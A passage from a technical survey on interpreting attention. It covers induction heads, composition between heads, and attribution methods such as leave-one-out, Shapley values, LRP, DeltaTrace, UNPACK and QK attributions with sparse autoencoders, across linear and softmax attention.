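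*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) tracks the three factors as they emerge in training. Its two-layer softmax model reads pairs of items and labels, then sees one of the items again and has to give its label. Each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it, which keeps the paths separate. The paper proves that if the weights start at zero and the data have no preferred directions, training changes the weights along only 19 directions, however large the model is.

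Of these 19 numbers, three grew large. The previous-token factor controls how strongly each label attends to the item before it, the matching factor controls how strongly the repeated item matches the stored one, and the copying factor controls how strongly the model outputs the label it finds. When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 at zero, the model learned the task slightly faster. They also proved that, in this reduced model, the copying factor always emerges first and the previous-token factor last. The time until all three have emerged grows with the square of the number of pairs.

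*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that, on prose, under 2% of attention goes to tokens that follow an earlier copy of the current token (a one-token match). Tokens that follow a two-token match drew more than twice as much attention as those that follow a one-token match, and three-token matches drew more still. The study did not disable any heads, so it does not show what the predictions depend on.

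Longer matches need more composition. To check that the token before the current one also matches, an induction head can use Q-composition to bring that token into the query and K-composition to bring the token two places back into the key. If each matching token adds 1 to the score, a two-token match would get an attention weight of 2 in linear attention, twice that of a one-token match. With softmax, it would get about 2.7 times the weight of a one-token match.

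### What supplies the previous token without a softmax

A previous-token head must give the previous position a large attention weight and all others a weight close to zero. Softmax attention does this easily because the exponential turns a moderate lead in attention score into nearly all the weight. Linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights. If the head finds the previous position by comparing position vectors, the dimension of the keys limits how many positions it can distinguish.

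Within that limit, linear attention can learn the pattern. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models to output the previous token at each position, and analysed models much wider than the text is long. With softmax attention, the loss fell abruptly once there were about 300 training sequences. With linear attention, the head first learned to attend to all positions equally. The shift by one position then appeared gradually as the amount of data grew, and was sharp at 800 sequences.

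Most current linear layers have a simpler source in their short convolution. If the convolution passes on only the preceding position's key, B's key is already the key of A, and the attention score becomes

$$q_t \cdot k_{i-1} = x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_{i-1}$$

while the value still comes from position $i$. A single layer can then do the work of an induction head, with a term of degree 3 instead of 5. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) starts from the same question, whether a small change to attention lets one layer do what normally takes two.

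In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested which of these mechanisms small trained models use. The models were given 32 pairs of symbols, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", followed by one of the letters, and had to output the number paired with it. The researchers then replaced the letter in the relevant pair, which made the models fail, and restored the original activations at one position between the two layers. If restoring them at the number's position brings back the correct answer, the first layer must have stored the letter there, as a previous-token head does.

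| Model (width 256) | Probability of the right answer, intact | Restored at the number | Restored at the final letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 98.5% | 98.5% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 5% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

The Based model alternates short convolutions with linear attention and behaves like the softmax model. Its convolution moves the letter to the number, and the linear attention retrieves the number. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the answer had already reached the final position after one layer. Mamba's convolution associates the letter with the number inside that layer. Both Based and Mamba failed when the convolution was too short to include the previous token.

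However, *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) reports that a one-layer Mamba reached 98% on a similar task without its convolution and 99% with it, and attributes this to the recurrence, which processes the tokens in order. A decay gate can favour recent positions, since a gate of 0.1 makes each write ten times weaker at the next step. Arora and colleagues also found that Mamba could do without its convolution on another task, where the two halves of a pair need not be neighbours, and that it then learned a two-layer induction mechanism. So a convolution is a convenient source of the previous token, but probably not the only one that these models can learn to use.

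### Which terms matter in a trained model

To find out which heads compose, Elhage and colleagues compared the size of a product of weights with the sizes of its parts. For K-composition between an earlier head $h$ and a later head $g$, the measure is

$$\frac{\|W_{QK}^g W_{OV}^h\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^g\|_F\, \|W_{OV}^h\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For Q-composition, the transpose of $W_{QK}^g$ takes its place, and for V-composition $W_{OV}^g$ does. They subtracted the value that random matrices of the same shape would give. Because the formula contains only products, it does not depend on how the model splits them into separate matrices.

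They applied it to a two-layer softmax model with 12 heads per layer. Their original figure showed only K-composition, between one previous-token head in the first layer and several induction heads in the second. They later found that, because of a software bug, they had computed a different quantity, one that responds strongly to the pairing in an induction head and filters out other composition. The corrected figure keeps the strong link to the previous-token head but shows more composition than they first reported. In particular, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

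A large norm shows that a head is sensitive to another head's output, but not how the head uses that output, so Elhage and colleagues also computed the eigenvalues of the match and copy factors. For all the induction heads, both sets were strongly positive, as expected if the heads match a token with itself and then copy. In a linear-attention model, this check would also need the sign of the previous-token weight, because only the sign of the product of all three factors is fixed.

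*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked K-composition scores during the training of a two-layer model. In later stages, the scores fell between the induction heads and first-layer heads other than the previous-token heads.

Many weak virtual heads could matter together even if the norm of each pair is small. Elhage and colleagues therefore ran the model repeatedly to remove all paths through more than a given number of heads at once. The first run records the attention patterns, and all later runs reuse them. In the second run, each head saves its output and adds zero to the residual stream. In every later run, each head adds the output it saved in the previous run and saves its new one.

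For example, a two-layer model might have one position, one head per layer, and a stream that starts at 1. If the frozen attention weights are 2 and 3 and both output-value products are 1, the full model gives $(1+2)(1+3) = 12$.

| Run | First head adds | Second head adds | Output | Paths added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | direct path |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | single heads |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 12 | virtual head |

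In the third run, the second head reads a stream of $1 + 2 = 3$ and outputs 9, which is saved and used in the fourth run. A model with $L$ layers needs $L + 2$ runs, although the number of paths grows exponentially with $L$.

Elhage and colleagues measured the loss after each run and found that the virtual heads had only a small effect. The single-head paths mattered much more, especially those through the second layer. They expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models, which have many more of them. The test doesn't measure the effects of Q- and K-composition, because the frozen patterns preserve them, and the induction heads depend on K-composition. Variants of the algorithm could isolate those effects. Adhikari used targeted ablations to find which kinds of composition a two-layer model relies on in the task with two names.

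### Can anyone read so many terms?

The number of terms in a path expansion grows exponentially with the number of layers. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion, even with frozen attention patterns. A decomposition of that size may not explain anything, even if it is exact.

One reply is that most paths can be pruned because they contribute little. Dong and colleagues tested this on three six-layer softmax models with two or three heads per layer, trained to memorise labels, sort letters and find the outermost points of a set. They made predictions using only random samples of paths of a given length, where length is the number of heads a path passes through. Predictions from paths through one head were more than 80%, 60% and 65% accurate on the three tasks, while predictions from long paths were little better than guessing.

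This evidence does not transfer directly to linear attention. Dong and colleagues attribute the weakness of long paths to softmax weights being positive and adding up to one. Each head on a path therefore averages over positions, and after several averages all positions look alike. Linear attention does not constrain its weights this way. A random sample could also miss the few long paths that matter, and testing long paths alone may not show what they add to the short ones.

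Ranking the terms by size is another way to reduce their number. For networks made of linear blocks, Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest ranking by the norm of each path's weight product. In linear attention this norm can mislead, because a term's size also depends on how many times the input enters it. In the example with the layers $x + x^3$, composition supplies about 14% of the output at $x = 0.5$ and 98% at $x = 2$, with the same weights. Layer normalisation also rescales the stream by a different amount at each layer, and Elhage and colleagues note that this makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

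The terms are also far from independent, since they all come from the same few matrices. In the regression models of *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning*, the degree of the polynomial can grow exponentially with depth, but the dimension of the set of polynomials the models can express grows only linearly. The number of terms therefore overstates how much there is to learn about such a model.

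We can also avoid most of the growth by stopping the paths at each layer. We treat the output of each earlier head as a unit, without tracing it back to the tokens, and measure how much it contributes to a later head's query, key or value. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, this leaves about 29,000 connections. Explaining an induction head then takes several steps. We find that it attends to B, expand that attention score to find the previous-token head, and expand that head's score in turn. Each step is short, but we have to choose which connections to follow, and it is easy to miss an effect spread over many weak connections.

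## Does a position's term show what that position caused?

To find out what an input caused, we can remove it and run the model again. The resulting change in the score is the input's leave-one-out effect. In a single layer of plain linear attention, this effect equals the input's position term, so we can compute it from one run. The equality no longer holds once the layer has a softmax or overwrites its state, or once a second layer takes the first layer's output as input.

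### Where the two agree

Delete a position $j$ that comes before the current one. Every remaining term depends only on its own position's vector and on the current one, so none of them changes. If $s_c^{(-j)}$ is the score of candidate $c$ without position $j$, then

$$s_c - s_c^{(-j)} = \sum_h \big(q_t^h \cdot k_j^h\big)\,\big(u_c \cdot W_O^h v_j^h\big)$$

In the example with three positions, the terms are 3, −2 and −2, and the score is −1. Deleting position 2 raises the score to 1, so the effect of position 2 is −2, the same as its term. The combined effect of several earlier positions is the sum of their terms.

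The rule holds only if the other positions keep their vectors and the divisor of any final normalisation stays fixed. It doesn't apply to the current position, which supplies the query for every term. Deleting a word moves the later words forward, which matters if the model encodes positions, so it is safer to mask the word and leave the gap.

### What the softmax does to removal

Softmax weights add up to one, so removing a position frees weight for the others. With one head, and $e_j$ for the value effect of position $j$, the score is $a_j e_j$ plus $(1-a_j)$ times the score without position $j$. Rearranging gives

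$$s_c - s_c^{(-j)} = a_j\,\big(e_j - s_c^{(-j)}\big)$$

A position's term is only $a_j e_j$, but the effect of removing the position depends on how its value effect compares with the average of what the other positions would supply in its place.

In the softmax version of the example, the term of position 2 was about −0.71. Removing this position raises the weight on position 1 from 0.26 to 0.88 and the score from 0.14 to 2.88. The leave-one-out effect is therefore about −2.74, almost four times the term. A position can affect the score even if its term is zero. The fourth position, which we added to the example earlier, had a term of zero, but removing it raises the score from 0.08 to 0.14.

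Removal can also understate what a position does. Suppose a softmax head sees only two positions, with the same key and the same value. Removing either one doesn't change the head's output, because the other then gets all the weight. In plain linear attention, removing either one would subtract that position's term from the score.

### Overwriting

In a layer with the delta rule, removing a position also removes its corrections to the state. The earlier delta-rule version of the example had a score of 2, which we could split exactly either by the original values or by the pseudo-values (what the head actually added to the state). Removal agrees with neither split throughout:

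| Position whose write we remove | Term by original value | Term by pseudo-value | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Without decay, the effect of removing a position's write is the product of two factors. The first is the pseudo-value's effect on the candidate, which accounts for what the position overwrote. The second is the dot product of the position's key with what remains of the query after the later tokens have acted on it, which accounts for how later positions changed that position's contribution. The effects in the last column add up to 4 instead of 2 because they count some interactions between positions more than once.

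### Depth

In a deeper model, removing a position also changes the later positions that read from it. In the induction-head example, with the text "A B ... A", the decomposition with frozen attention patterns assigned the whole contribution of 6 to B's position. Removing the first A would also remove that contribution, so the leave-one-out effects of the first A and B add up to 12.

In plain linear attention of any depth, deleting a position removes exactly those terms of the multiplied-out polynomial that contain that position's embedding. A term that involves three positions therefore counts towards three leave-one-out effects. Each effect correctly measures what removing one position does, but the effects don't divide the score among the positions.

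### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text classifiers and question-answering models that used softmax attention on top of a recurrent network. They compared each word's attention weight with the change in the prediction when they left that word out. The average rank correlation was between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the data set and class. They also found very different attention weights that gave nearly the same prediction. In one negative film review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but the prediction stayed the same when they moved the attention to other words.

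Agreement with leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher in simpler models that processed each word separately before the attention layer than in recurrent models. In the recurrent models, each position's vector contained information from the rest of the text, so the attention weight on a position was not the weight on its word. Transformers with several layers have the same problem.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights of trained classifiers and found that larger weights tended to matter more, but were only a noisy guide. Rankings based on gradients sometimes predicted the effects of the changes better. Wiegreffe and Pinter clarified when attention weights can be informative. This dispute was about the weights without the effects of the values. Position terms include those effects, so part of the criticism doesn't apply to them, but the part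 about mixing between positions still does.

### Dividing a product between its factors

If we want shares that add up to the score, we have to divide interactions. Suppose an attention weight rises from 1 to 3 and a value effect from 2 to 5. Their product rises from 2 to 15, a change of 13. Changing only the weight adds 4, and changing only the value effect adds 3. The remaining 6 appears only when both change. Splitting that 6 equally gives the weight a total share of 7 and the value effect a total share of 6.

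We get the same answer by averaging over the order of the changes. If the weight changes first, it adds 4, and if it changes second, it adds 10, which averages 7. This average over all possible orders is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) lists the properties that single it out:

- The shares add up to the total.
- A player who never changes the result gets nothing.
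- Players who always contribute the same amount get equal shares.
- If the result is a sum of two games, the shares are the sums of the shares in each.

The last property suits linear attention, because we can divide each term separately and add up the shares. An argument in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) shows how to divide each term. An interaction appears only when its last member is added, and in a random order each member is equally likely to be last, so each gets an equal share. For the induction term, the three positions (the first A, B and the second A) get 2 each.

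*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that a variable's Shapley share of a product does not depend on how many times the variable appears in it. For example, $x_1$ gets half of $x_1^3 x_2$, even though it appears three times. A position's share therefore depends on what we count as the players. In one linear-attention layer, a term contains the current position once, as the query, and an earlier position twice, as the key and value. Each position gets half the term if positions are the players, but the earlier position gets two thirds if the query, key and value are separate players.

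Computing Shapley values generally requires evaluating every subset of the inputs. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) offers a faster exact method for functions that are sums of products. Plain linear-attention scores have this form, but the number of products grows very quickly with depth.

### Relevance propagation on linear attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) avoids the subsets by working backward through the network. It starts with the output score and, at each linear layer, divides the score among the layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions. The total stays the same from layer to layer, but this alone does not guarantee a sensible division. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that under some rules an input with no effect can still receive a share of the score.

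A variant called CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. In one plain linear layer, it returns the position terms. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, objected that this ignores how the model computed the weights. Their rule divides a product's relevance equally between its factors. They derived it from the Shapley value with a reference of zero, where the whole product is interaction and each of two factors therefore gets half. For the softmax, they use a local linear approximation that does not pass on all of the relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that one can treat the missing part as a bias, because a softmax gives nonzero weights even when all its inputs are zero.

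When a product has more than two factors, halving gives shares that depend on how the multiplications are grouped. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4 = 24$. The factors get 6, 6 and 12 if a network computes $(2 \cdot 3) \cdot 4$, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $2 \cdot (3 \cdot 4)$. Each factor's leave-one-out effect is 24 either way, and a three-way Shapley split would give each factor 8.

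Linear attention has just this kind of freedom, because a program can either compute the attention weights first or build the state first. Here is how the rules divide the score of −1 in the example without softmax:

| Rule | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 (current) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights constant | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Shapley value, positions as players | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Equal thirds for query, key and value | 2 | −1.33 | −1.67 |
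| Halving, queries and keys first | 2.25 | −1.5 | −1.75 |
| Halving, state first | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

All five rows add up to −1. Only the first gives the leave-one-out effects of positions 1 and 2.

You et al. tested the effect of bracketing in a trained model. They built two versions of a small linear-attention network, with the same weights but a different order of multiplication, to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. The network read each 14-by-14-pixel image as a sequence of 196 positions, and accuracy was about 85%. The researchers computed leave-one-out effects by setting one pixel at a time to zero.

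The two versions' AttnLRP scores correlated at only 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a line from a reference input to the actual one, gave identical scores for both versions, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out. So a method's scores can be independent of the bracketing and still predict the effects of removal badly. The negative sign is hard to interpret because the researchers rescaled all scores to add up to one for each image, and dividing by a negative total reverses the sign of a correlation.

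They then tested BERT, a softmax model, on short sentences from film reviews in SST and longer film reviews in IMDB. In the table, "agreement" is the correlation with leave-one-out. The removal test measures how much more removing the highest-ranked tokens first worsens the prediction than removing the lowest-ranked first. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Ranking | SST: agreement | SST: removal test | IMDB: agreement | IMDB: removal test |
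|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, treating the attention weights as constants more than doubled the agreement with leave-one-out. Most of the gain came from the later layers. Agreement was 0.55 when only layers 7 to 12 were treated this way, compared with 0.29 for only layers 1 to 6. On IMDB, all the differences in agreement were small. You et al. attribute the lower agreement without this change to the softmax rule, because a local approximation can miss the large change caused by removing a token.

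But leave-one-out does not give the best ranking of tokens in the removal test, and on IMDB it does much worse than either form of LRP. One likely reason is that a long review expresses its opinion many times, so removing any single word changes little. The IMDB test also removed tokens in blocks of 16, while the leave-one-out effects came from removing single tokens. How a method compares with others therefore depends on whether we remove one word or many. Achtibat and colleagues had found AttnLRP better than CP-LRP in removal tests on larger models.

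### DeltaTrace

*DeltaTrace* (October 2026) compares the log-probability the model gives the same response under the original prompt and under a reference prompt. The reference prompt removes all the context tokens under study by replacing each with an end-of-sequence token. The method then divides the difference in log-probability into contributions.

Ordinary backpropagation uses each operation's slope at the original input, which is accurate only for small changes. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the secant, the straight line through the operation's values in the two runs. For example, if an operation squares its input, and the input is 3 in the original run and 1 in the other, the outputs differ by 8. The slope at 3 is 6, which would predict a difference of 12. The secant slope is $8/2 = 4$, which gives the correct difference of 8.

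For a product, DeltaTrace splits the interaction equally between the two factors, which is the same as multiplying each factor's change by the other factor's mean over the two runs. In the example above, the weight gets $2 \cdot 3.5 = 7$ and the value effect gets $3 \cdot 2 = 6$. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, where values, keys, queries and gates all change together, the method computes two exact splits of the change, swapping the roles of the two runs, and averages them.

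Each local rule reproduces its operation's change exactly, so the tokens' contributions add up to the measured difference. The contributions can be positive or negative, and we can sum them over a sentence or a passage. However, other ways of dividing the difference can give the same total. With a reference of zero, the equal split for products gives the factors of $(2 \cdot 3) \cdot 4$ contributions of 6, 6 and 12, the same as LRP. A token's contribution is also not its leave-one-out effect, because the method never removes tokens one at a time.

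Its main rival is FlashTrace, which Pan, Liu and colleagues developed in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026) for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Older methods assign most of the importance to that reasoning. In one retrieval task with long reasoning, one such method, AttnLRP, gave the reasoning tokens over 90% of the total importance and found fewer than 10% of the relevant input tokens. FlashTrace therefore traces the answer to the reasoning, then the reasoning to the input. It measures how much a vector would shrink without a given contribution and counts negative results as zero, so it cannot identify tokens that oppose the response. Pan and colleagues describe their scores as contributions of information rather than direct causal effects.

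*DeltaTrace* compares the two on 13 tasks with 1,243 examples. The test masks tokens in 20 steps, starting with the highest-ranked, and measures the area under the response's log-probability curve. A smaller area means the log-probability falls sooner. Qwen3-8B uses only softmax attention, while Qwen3.5-9B combines it with Gated DeltaNet layers.

| Task | Qwen3-8B: FlashTrace | Qwen3-8B: DeltaTrace | Qwen3.5-9B: FlashTrace | Qwen3.5-9B: DeltaTrace |
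|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 keys | 0.068 | 0.072 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Look up 4 keys | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.158 |
| Look up 8 keys | 0.352 | 0.429 | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| Find 8 values of one key | 0.183 | 0.116 | 0.251 | 0.221 |
| Follow 10 variable assignments | 0.143 | 0.140 | 0.154 | 0.156 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.349 | 0.232 | 0.378 | 0.264 |
| Combine facts (HotpotQA) | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.215 | 0.147 |

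DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace on 10 of the 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B and on 9 with the hybrid. It did worse on every task that asked for several keys at once, on both models, and slightly worse on the longest chain of assignments on the hybrid. But on the same multi-key tasks, it found more of the sentences that contained the answers. With eight keys on the hybrid, the top tenth of its ranking included 14.6% of this evidence, compared with 10.7% for FlashTrace. So a ranking can find more of the evidence even when masking its top tokens damages the response less.

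The masking test also suits DeltaTrace because it masks with the end-of-sequence token, which DeltaTrace uses as its reference. Checking whether a method finds the supporting evidence is a more independent test. On HotpotQA with the hybrid model, DeltaTrace's ranking included all the supporting facts for 95.8% of questions, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace. On Qwen3-8B, AttnLRP did slightly better than DeltaTrace, at 87.5% compared with 85.4%.

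### Contributions from a single run

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen et al., May 2026) assigns credit using a single run. It treats both attention layers and MLPs as lookups that select some entries and add up their values. Its method, UNPACK, first divides a head's contribution among positions, much as position terms do. It then splits each position's share equally among the query, key and value, and divides each third among the earlier components that produced that vector. UNPACK repeats these steps until all the credit has reached the input tokens. In a plain linear layer, this would give the row of equal thirds in the table above.

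The method divides by sums in which positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel, which makes some shares enormous. Chen and colleagues therefore set a minimum size for the divisor. Without this minimum, their token rankings did no better than chance. Linear attention could make the problem worse because its attention weights can also be negative.

One of several intervention tests of UNPACK cut the connections from single components to later layers in five Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and measured how much the models' predictions worsened. Within a layer, the rank correlation between this damage and UNPACK's measure of the connection was 0.72 to 0.86 for connections to attention heads and 0.86 to 0.96 for connections to MLPs.

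Earlier experiments on the task with Alice and Bob had shown that certain heads in GPT-2 Small suppress the repeated name by changing the queries of the heads that output a name. On the same task, with the first layer's heads left out, UNPACK ranked the suppressing heads first among the sources of those queries but only tenth among the sources of the keys.

They also removed input tokens from 300 ordinary sentences in order of credit, once starting with the least important tokens and once with the most important. The target's probability differed between the two orders by 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.066 for AttnLRP and 0.049 for CP-LRP. The difference was 0.084 for an older method that traces only values and ignores signs, so this test gives little reason to prefer the more detailed division.

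Contribution and causal effect differed most clearly in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Heads in this layer received a lot of credit in the task with two names, but nearly as much in control texts where no name was repeated and there was nothing to suppress. By contrast, heads that earlier interventions had linked to the task lost much of their credit in the controls. One of them appeared among the sources of the suppressing heads in 96.5% of cases in the original texts and 55.5% in the controls. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first layer acts like a constant bias that contributes to every prediction. They could separate this bias from the task only because they had matched control texts, which they lacked for a second task, completing a range of years.

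## What carries over to softmax attention and MLP layers?

Models that use mostly linear attention usually keep some softmax layers, and nearly all language models have MLPs. Two of the sums from the linear case stay exact in a softmax layer. The attention score is still $x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_i$, which is linear in each vector, so it splits into parts whenever the vectors do. The head's output is still a weighted sum of values, so it splits into one term per position if we record the attention weights and treat them as constants.

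The softmax comes between these two sums. Raising one position's score lowers the other positions' weights, and applying the softmax to a sum of scores does not give a sum of the corresponding weights. The activation functions in MLPs do not preserve sums either.

### Frozen attention patterns

If we freeze the attention patterns, we can calculate exactly how changing a value affects the score, but not how changing a query or key does. In the softmax version of the example with three positions, the weights were 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04, and the score was 0.14. If we change the value effect at position 2 from −1 to −2, the frozen sum correctly gives a new score of −0.56. If we change the key at position 2 instead, the frozen sum stays at 0.14, although the real score changes.

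*Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a language model arrives at its output on one prompt. The method replaces the MLPs with a transcoder, a network that imitates them using features. A feature is a direction in the model's vectors that is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning. With this replacement and the attention patterns frozen, each feature's influence on later features is linear.

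Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that these graphs, which come from their own group's method, leave out the most important step for many prompts. In their example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it does not explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than to another word.

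### Splitting an attention score by feature

Kamath and colleagues fill this gap by splitting the attention scores. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to write a model's vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Let $d_f$ be the direction of feature $f$, and let $z_f$ and $z'_f$ be its strengths at the current position and at position $i$. Then

$$x_t = \sum_f z_f\, d_f + b + \varepsilon, \qquad x_i = \sum_g z'_g\, d_g + b + \varepsilon'$$

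where $b$ is a constant bias and the $\varepsilon$ terms are what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Multiplying out gives one term for each pair of features:

$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_i = \sum_{f,g} z_f\, z'_g\, \big(d_f^\top W_{QK}\, d_g\big) + \text{terms with } b, \varepsilon \text{ or } \varepsilon'$$

These terms are called QK attributions. With 50 active features at each position, there are 2,704 of them, including those with the bias and the error, and researchers look at the largest. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that the bracket depends only on the weights, while the input determines how strongly each pair counts. The brackets therefore form a table like the one for pairs of tokens in a one-layer model, but for pairs of features. The same expansion works with pieces of the weight matrices in place of features.

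Layer normalisation requires a recorded divisor, as before. Rotary position embeddings make $W_{QK}$ depend on the distance between the two positions.

To know which heads' scores to examine, Kamath and colleagues compute head loadings. The loading of head $h$ on the connection from a feature $s$ at one position to a feature $r$ at a later position is

$$z_s\, z_r\, \big(d_r^\top W_{OV}^h\, d_s\big)\, a^h$$

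where $a^h$ is the recorded attention weight between the two positions. This is a position term with a later feature in place of the candidate token. To avoid tracing long paths through many heads, they use features at every layer, so each connection crosses only one. The price is that connections through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

### Aunt Sally, multiple choice and the banana

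In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copy "Sally" combine a general match for names with a match for names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested the second match by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally", but only in the heads with high loadings, about 3–10% of all heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

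They suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. Freezing attention patterns is therefore also a useful control in experiments.

The key at "Sally" must also encode that "Aunt" came before it. This information comes from heads that match a first name with a preceding title, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". In the textbook account of induction, a previous-token head supplies this kind of information for any pair of words. Kamath and colleagues left out the effects of position, though these probably matter when a text mentions several names with titles.

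A longer name such as "Aunt Mary Sue" gives two separate matches when the prompt later repeats "Aunt Mary". Features for "Mary" match features for the token after "Mary", and features for names of aunts and uncles match each other. The cross terms between the two kinds are weak, so the table of feature pairs has rank at least 2.

In the multiple-choice case, the model must choose the year the Second World War ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865. The relevant heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Part of the attention score comes from the constant bias in the query, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any text. Another part comes from a feature that indicates the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues checked the role of the "correct answer" feature by weakening it at the right option and adding it at a wrong one, which changed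 the model's answer. They could not work out how the model computes the feature, because the autoencoder's errors hid the inputs from other tokens.

In the third case, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". They found two sets of heads that compare the colour in the question with the banana directly, although they had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and then compare the two colours. "Concordance heads" attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and "discordance heads" do so when they don't. Each set then writes its own signal, which later leads to "Yes" or "No".

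Adding a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads turned "Yes" into "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also flip the answer. The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. The softmax fixes these signs, which are arbitrary in plain linear attention.

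These interventions are good evidence of what a head does on the prompts tested, but they do not establish what it does in general. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined the multiple-choice head on a broad sample of text, and none of the examples with the strongest activity were multiple-choice questions. The head also picks out relevant content in dialogues and in texts whose sentiment the model has to classify, using different features in each case. Another head attends from the second token of a year to the first, such as from "776" to "1" in "1776". The QK attributions suggest that it does this for all years from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

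### Why the other positions lost

QK attributions explain a position's score, but its weight also depends on the scores of other positions. Suppose a head's match for any name adds 3 to the attention score, and its match for an aunt's name adds another 2. "Sally", the aunt's name, then has a score of 5. If the text also mentions a friend called Tom, "Tom" has a score of 3, and an ordinary word might have 0. The softmax gives "Sally" a weight of 0.88 and "Tom" 0.12. The match for names is the largest term in the score for "Sally", but "Tom" has the same term, so "Sally" has more weight than "Tom" because of the smaller match for an aunt's name.

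The competition between any two positions still splits exactly, because the shared denominator cancels:

$$\ln \frac{a_{t,i}}{a_{t,j}} = x_t^\top W_{QK}\,(x_i - x_j)$$

In the example, the difference is 2, so "Sally" gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of "Tom". *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) likewise decomposes relative attention, the score of one position compared with those of the others. In its toy model, the decomposition became sparse during training. When only one relevant pair of features was present, eventually only one component contributed significantly.

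But a long text has thousands of competing positions, and some heads work mainly by giving most of them low scores. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and state that all are in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, one head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. The country's query pointed away from the keys of its own cities, with an average cosine of −0.47, and was nearly unrelated to the keys of foreign ones, at +0.01. The foreign city received the most attention of the five although its key barely matched the query, so its own terms could not explain the result. Without a softmax, this head would give the country's own cities negative weights and the foreign city a weight near zero.

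Kamath and colleagues can inspect the negative terms at every position but cannot automatically find the ones that determined the outcome.

### Choosing the features in advance

Ge and colleagues had already split scores by feature with sparse autoencoders in 2024. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a dictionary from labels instead. They used the task with Alice and Bob in GPT-2 Small and labelled each prompt with the repeated name, the other name and their order. The query of one name-copying head contained all three. Sparse autoencoders also found interpretable features for the task, but editing these features gave less control over the model than editing with the label-based dictionary. The autoencoders tended to miss a relevant property if another was slightly stronger. In a QK attribution,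 a missed property would end up in the error terms.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, need no dictionary. They choose a property, such as belonging to the category the prompt asks for, and collect queries and keys for which the property matches and others for which it doesn't. They then compute

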